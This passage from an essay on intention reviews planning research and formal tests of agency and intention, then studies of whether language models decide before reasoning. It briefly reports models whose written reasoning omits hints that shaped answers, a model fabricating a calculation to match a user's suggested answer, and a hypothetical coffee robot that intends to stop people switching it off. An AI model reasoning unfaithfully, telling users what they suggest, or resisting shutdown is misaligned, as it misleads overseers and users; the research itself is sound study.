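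Even 0.36 may be too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Sheeran and colleagues found strong evidence of this bias. One correction, which fills in the results that seem to be missing, only lowered the average to 0.35. A stricter Bayesian method lowered it to 0.15, with a range of 0.08 to 0.22.

Whether the man should go to the pub depends on which estimate is right. Suppose he would normally leave at nine on half of such evenings, and that his urge to stay varies from one evening to the next along a bell curve. A plan with an effect of 0.65 would raise his chance of leaving to 74%, one with an effect of 0.27 to 61%, and one with an effect of 0.15 to 56%. He needs a 57% chance for going out to be worth the risk, so on the lowest estimate a sophisticated agent should stay at home even with a plan.

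Two meta-analyses published in 2026 covered narrower groups of studies. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (Melum and Martiny-Huenger, 2026) included only trials with true if-then plans and a control group that was encouraged to make the same change. In 12 comparisons with 2,399 adults, those who made if-then plans reported eating about 0.3 of a portion more fruit and vegetables a day than the control groups. No study checked what they actually ate.

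In *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, Breitwieser and Reinelt (2026) combined 52 results from 12,957 children and tested how much the overall result depended on the method. They had agreed on their methods with the journal in advance.

| Method | Average effect |
|---|---|
| All 52 results | 0.31 |
| Leaving out outliers | 0.18 |
| Correcting for small studies that report larger effects | 0.15 |
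| Allowing for unpublished non-significant results | 0.38 |
| Leaving out results at high risk of bias | 0.47 or 0.52 |

The last row has two figures because the risk of bias depends on whether we consider all the children who were told to plan or only those who planned properly. The small studies seem to have inflated the average, but 36 of the 52 results were not statistically significant, so researchers evidently reported at least some of their failures. Most of the studies measured the outcome within a day, so they provide little evidence about plans that have to last.

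### Whether the plans go beyond desire

Both groups in these experiments usually have the same goal, so a difference in their behavior is evidence against the simplest version of Hobbes's view, on which only the strength of people's wants matters. Something the planners stored beforehand affected what they did later. It was probably not a new desire for the goal, though a Hobbesian could suggest that it was a new desire to do as planned.

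The plan they stored may be more like a habit than one of Holton's resolutions. Breitwieser and Reinelt describe two processes that laboratory experiments support. The plan makes its cue easier to notice, and it links the cue to the act so closely that the act follows quickly and without a conscious decision. A man with such a plan reaches for his coat when the clock strikes nine without having to decide, whereas Holton's man leaves even though he wants to stay and thinks staying would be better.

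Many of the failures that plans prevent also come from forgetting rather than a change of mind, as when a woman wants a screening but never gets round to booking it. Some experiments come closer to testing temptation. In the 1970s, Charlotte Patterson and Walter Mischel gave preschool children a dull task and used a talking toy clown to try to distract them. The children worked longer if they had a plan for what to do when the clown spoke. Breitwieser and Reinelt also found larger effects in younger children and, in some analyses, in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, as one would expect if plans can partly substitute for self-control.

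Plans also seem to need a desire for the goal, since they work better for people who care more about it. This fits Kavka's claim that an intention depends on reasons for the act. But the studies don't show what happens when the desire fades at the critical moment, because they mostly record what people did and seldom what they preferred just before. The children who ignored the clown may have wanted to play and kept working anyway, as Holton would say, or the plan may have turned their attention back to the task before they wanted anything else.

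## Judging from outside whether a system has formed an intention

Anyone with access to the internals of Bobby, the household robot, can read its intentions from its list of dated actions. Most systems contain no such list. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* that engineers can write intentions into a program explicitly, but a program trained by trial and error contains no explicit record of them. An observer has to infer them from what the program does and what it would do in other circumstances.

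"Intention" also has several senses. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) notes that the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe distinguished intending to do something in the future, doing one thing with the intention of bringing about another, and doing something intentionally. On Monday, the woman with the bad tooth intends to see the dentist on Thursday. On Thursday, she sits in the chair with the intention of having the tooth filled. Most formal criteria concern only the second sense, the reason for an act. Hobbes could accept that an agent acted for a reason and still deny that it was ever in a state beyond wanting.

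### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) starts with the more basic question of whether a system is an agent at all. It defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

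The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. A mouse that wants the cheese should switch to the left if it learns that the cheese is now usually there. It should also switch if the ice gets so bad that it slips three times in four.

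A further experiment separates means from ends. The experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

To apply this test, an observer doesn't need to know what the system believes or wants, but must be able to change how the world works and let the system find out. A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most programs trained by trial and error the same way, because the finished program no longer adapts, but training would have produced a different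 program if the program's actions had had different effects.

The test can mistake a habit for foresight. The mouse may learn of a change through repeated trials, and the experimenter measures its behaviour after it has learned. By then, the learner that stores only a number for each lever would have switched too. Outcome devaluation avoids this problem by testing the animal before it can learn from new experience. Kenton and colleagues also prove that their method finds exactly the right agents only under strong assumptions, including that agents always choose what is best for them and that only decisions adapt in this way. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts their definition under the name "functional agency", which leaves open whether the system experiences anything.

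### Louis and the bomb

Even if a system is an agent, some effects of its acts will be side effects. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposes roughly that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its act been unable to affect that outcome. In the paper's example, Louis will inherit if his cousin Rufus dies, so he plants a bomb at the table where Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. He wouldn't have planted it if it couldn't affect Rufus, but he would have if it couldn't affect Sibella. He therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

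This simple version fails if Louis wants them both dead. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus, so he would seem to intend neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for a smallest set of outcomes such that, if they were all going to happen anyway, some other act would be at least as good for the agent. The agent intends to affect everything in that set.

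Suppose the deaths Louis wants are worth 100 to him in total and the risk of prison subtracts 20, so planting the bomb is worth 80. The table shows what doing nothing is worth.

| What will happen anyway | Louis wants only Rufus dead | Louis wants both dead equally |
|---|---|---|
| Neither death | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus's death | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella's death | 0 | 50 |
| Both deaths | 100 | 100 |

If a bomber wants only Rufus dead, doing nothing becomes better for him than planting the bomb once Rufus is going to die anyway. If he wants both Rufus and the other victim dead, doing nothing becomes better only when both deaths are certain, so he intends both.

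To apply the definition, an observer has to know the agent's probabilities and values, and the alternatives to compare the act with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He could have taken another job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents. He intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is the other job.

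The result can also depend on which events the observer treats as separate. In one version of the trolley problem, a man pulls a lever to send a runaway trolley into someone on a side track, whose body stops it before it kills five others. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the person and another for the person dying, the man intends the hit, and the death is a side effect. If the model has only a variable for the death, and the death is what stops the trolley, he intends the death.

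Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have a separate definition for intending the act itself. The agent must have had an alternative, and the act must have been at least as good as any other by the agent's own beliefs and values. Many habits are intentional by this definition. A commuter who buys coffee by habit and still likes it does what is best by his own values, so his purchase is intentional even if he never considered it. They argue that Davidson's climber did not loosen his grip intentionally, because he no longer had an alternative when it slackened. An observer who thought he could still have held on would reach the opposite conclusion.

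### Guaranteeing an outcome and watching what changes

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a fault in how Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner identify the outcome an agent intends. In their example, an app recommends videos and gets a reward when its user keeps watching. The reward is highest when the user falls asleep with the app running, which the app can't influence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require an intended outcome to be the best one the agent considers possible. Under that requirement, the app would intend the user to "watch" by falling asleep, but wouldn't intend the user to watch because of the videos it picked. Ward and colleagues instead specify the circumstances in which the agent intends an outcome, and leave out those in which its choice makes no difference.

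The definition also covers means. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, operate the espresso machine and stop people switching it off before it finishes. It intends each of these steps, because it could leave a step out of its plan if that step were certain to happen anyway. But if Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car, he doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would have lit the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

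In a second version of the definition, the observer doesn't need to know what the agent believes or wants. The observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always makes the best choice and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

Researchers apply the second version to programs that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One program had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the coin was directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so the coin was not a sufficient reason for running there. Another program, which had trained with the coin in many places, did not run to the end when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. A complete test would also check every combination of outcomes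 that includes the coin, which is impractical.

Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. When a user who feared he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was already coming, it told him to chew the aspirin. By their criterion, GPT-4 had intended him to have an ambulance on the way. But a system with a sufficiently detailed set of habits can pass this test. GPT-4 could have learned from its training text which advice goes with which situation, without predicting what its own advice would cause.

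In another of their cases, a likely side effect looks like an intention. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the criterion implies that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would learn to make explosives. A more plausible explanation is that the added sentence drew attention to what the text was about. Telling a system that an outcome is certain also gives it other information, which may be what changes its behaviour.

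### The intention quotient

Cano Córdoba and colleagues measure intention in an uncertain environment without asking why the agent acted. For each situation, they calculate how likely the agent makes an outcome, and compare this with the lowest and highest probabilities it could have achieved. The intention quotient is

ρ = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The quotient is 1 if the agent makes the outcome as likely as possible and 0 if it makes it as unlikely as possible. The denominator, called the scope of agency, measures how much difference the agent could make to the outcome's likelihood. Quotients from several situations are combined by weighting each by its scope, so a choice that could hardly affect the outcome counts for little.

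Suppose a car hits a pedestrian, and an investigator works out the probability of a collision at three moments beforehand.

| Moment | Lowest possible | With this car's driving | Highest possible | Scope | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At the third moment, the car does nearly everything it can to avoid the pedestrian, but by then it can do very little. The weighted quotient is (0.60 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10) / 1.50 = 0.81. A simple average would be 0.60.

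Cano Córdoba tried the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a wet road, with a parked truck blocking its view. He required a scope of at least 0.5 to draw any conclusion. He took a quotient above 0.75 as evidence of intention and one below 0.25 as evidence against it. The quotient was 0.73, and the scope was only 0.18 because the car could have done little to prevent the collision. He therefore generated similar scenarios by changing the puddle, the truck or the pedestrian's caution, and calculated how the car would have driven in them.

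Cano Córdoba did this for three drivers. The first, which he had programmed to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance, scored 0.86 after 21 scenarios. A cautious driver scored 0.14 after 26. A reckless driver that ignored the pedestrian still scored 0.53 after 100, too close to the middle to support a conclusion. The method therefore separated malice from recklessness, at least for drivers built to be clear examples of each. He did not compare the method's conclusions with people's judgements.

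Side effects are a bigger problem for the quotient than for the criteria based on reasons. If Bob can only burn the garage or leave it alone, burning it gives the highest possible chance of destroying Alice's car, so his quotient for destroying the car is 1. Other scenarios would help, such as one in which Alice has parked elsewhere and Bob could still set fire to her car but doesn't.

Habits can score just as highly. A heavily trained rat that keeps pressing for food it now dislikes has a high quotient for obtaining the food. Cano Córdoba discusses a similar case, in which a car's camera confuses 30 and 80 on speed signs. The car appears to speed deliberately in slow zones, though it is trying to obey the limit. He argues that the result is still useful for accountability, because other road users face the same danger either way. But his argument supports holding the manufacturer responsible,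 and the manufacturer can be responsible even if the car did not intend to speed.

### When a high quotient counts as commitment

Cano Córdoba also uses the quotient to define commitment. An agent is committed to an outcome if, from some point on, its quotient stays above a chosen threshold whenever the outcome is neither nearly impossible nor nearly certain. This resembles Rao and Georgeff's single-minded commitment.

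With a threshold of 0.75, the car in the table is not committed if the investigator counts from the first moment, because its quotient falls to 0.10 at the third. But the definition allows the count to start at any moment, including the last. Once the collision has happened, it is certain and the requirement no longer applies. Read literally, the definition therefore classifies every driver who hits a pedestrian as committed to doing so. An investigator has to fix in advance how long the quotient must stay high.

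Even a quotient that stays high for a long time doesn't show that the agent has stored a decision. The agent in Cano Córdoba's main model has no memory, and its action depends only on the present situation. An agent that works out afresh at every step how to reach the same goal will have a high quotient throughout. Hobbes can explain its behaviour by its unchanged wants alone.

An observer could try to tell whether an agent has formed an intention or only has a preference by making another goal slightly more attractive after the agent has set out. Suppose an agent finds jobs in Lisbon and Oslo equally good and starts preparing for the one in Lisbon, and then the Oslo salary rises by one euro. An agent that only follows its current ranking should switch if its preparations would be just as useful in Oslo. A committed agent should carry on unless the rise is large enough to make it reconsider.

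### Whether a language model decides before it reasons

Language models often write out their reasoning before giving an answer. This reasoning may be deliberation that determines the answer, or it may justify an answer the model had already reached. If it determines the answer, changing the reasoning should often change the answer.

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The answers changed often on some tasks and rarely on others. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Paul Bogdan and colleagues measured how much individual sentences in a model's reasoning influenced its final answer. They had the model continue its reasoning 100 times from a given point, then compared the answers that followed a particular sentence with those that followed a sentence with a different meaning. Sentences that made a plan or went back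 on an earlier step tended to have the most influence. Where changing the reasoning changed the answer, the reasoning seems to have been at least partly a deliberation.

Other experiments suggest that models can settle on an answer first and justify it afterwards. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another, then asked the reverse in a separate conversation. Sometimes a model answered yes both times, or no both times, and gave a plausible argument for each answer. They found this pattern in 13% of cases for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The most likely explanation is that the model leaned towards yes or no before it considered the facts.

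Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in 25% of cases and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The written reasoning was evidently incomplete, but the model may still have been deliberating. A hint could influence which points come up and how much they count, just as liking a friend can affect how someone weighs the friend's advice without their noticing.

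Models can also settle on an answer partway through their reasoning. Anqi Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether the answer it had reached so far was correct. They stopped the model once the predicted probability was high enough, which cut the text by 24% without reducing accuracy. The last part of the reasoning was often unnecessary, though double-checking a sum usually changes nothing either.

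Evidence from inside a model can sometimes show whether its written reasoning led to its answer or was produced to justify one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answers. They gave it a problem that involved multiplying 5 by the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't calculate, and told it that the user had got 4. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, but the trace indicated that it had got this figure by dividing the user's answer by 5. On an easier problem, the steps it wrote matched those it had used, so the same model can deliberate in some cases and justify a given answer in others.

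"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku decided how to end a line of verse before writing it. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit", the word it went on to end the line with. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted activity for "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green".

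The researchers changed the state and the rest of the line changed with it, which is better evidence than a successful prediction. The state also does part of what Bratman expects of an intention, since it fixes an end for which the model then finds the means. But "rabbit" and "habit" were both active before the line began, and the model couldn't write both in the same place. The activity may therefore have been closer to two competing appetites, one of which was stronger.

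### Whether an announced plan persists

A model can announce a decision without having made one. Jen-tse Huang and colleagues (2025) asked language models to think of a number between 1 and 10 without revealing it, then asked whether it was a particular number, repeating this many times for each number. If a model had picked a number each time, its rates of yes answers for the ten numbers should add up to about 100%. Many of the models answered no to nearly every number. They had not stored a choice, but they kept answering as if they had.

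A model that writes down its plan can reread it at each step. Rauno Arike and colleagues (2025) gave models a goal at the start of a long task and then pressured them to pursue a competing one. All the models drifted from their goals to some extent, but the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting.

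Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business over even longer periods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs, but every model lost track in some runs, for example by forgetting orders or misreading delivery schedules. These failures didn't clearly coincide with the model running out of room for earlier text, so a lack of memory probably doesn't explain them.

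Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so these figures are a poor guide to how reliable current models are. The results also don't show why a model keeps to its goal. It may treat the matter as settled, or it may reread the instruction at every step and conclude each time that it should follow it.

An experimenter can test directly whether a language model has formed an intention by deleting the record of its decision. Suppose a model running a shop chooses between two equally good suppliers and writes down its choice. Before the next order, the experimenter removes that sentence from half of the runs, along with anything else that reveals the choice. If the model keeps to its supplier when it can read the sentence but picks either one when it can't, the sentence functioned as an intention. If it returns to the same supplier without the sentence, it may have already preferred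 that one, or stored the choice somewhere the experimenter didn't look.
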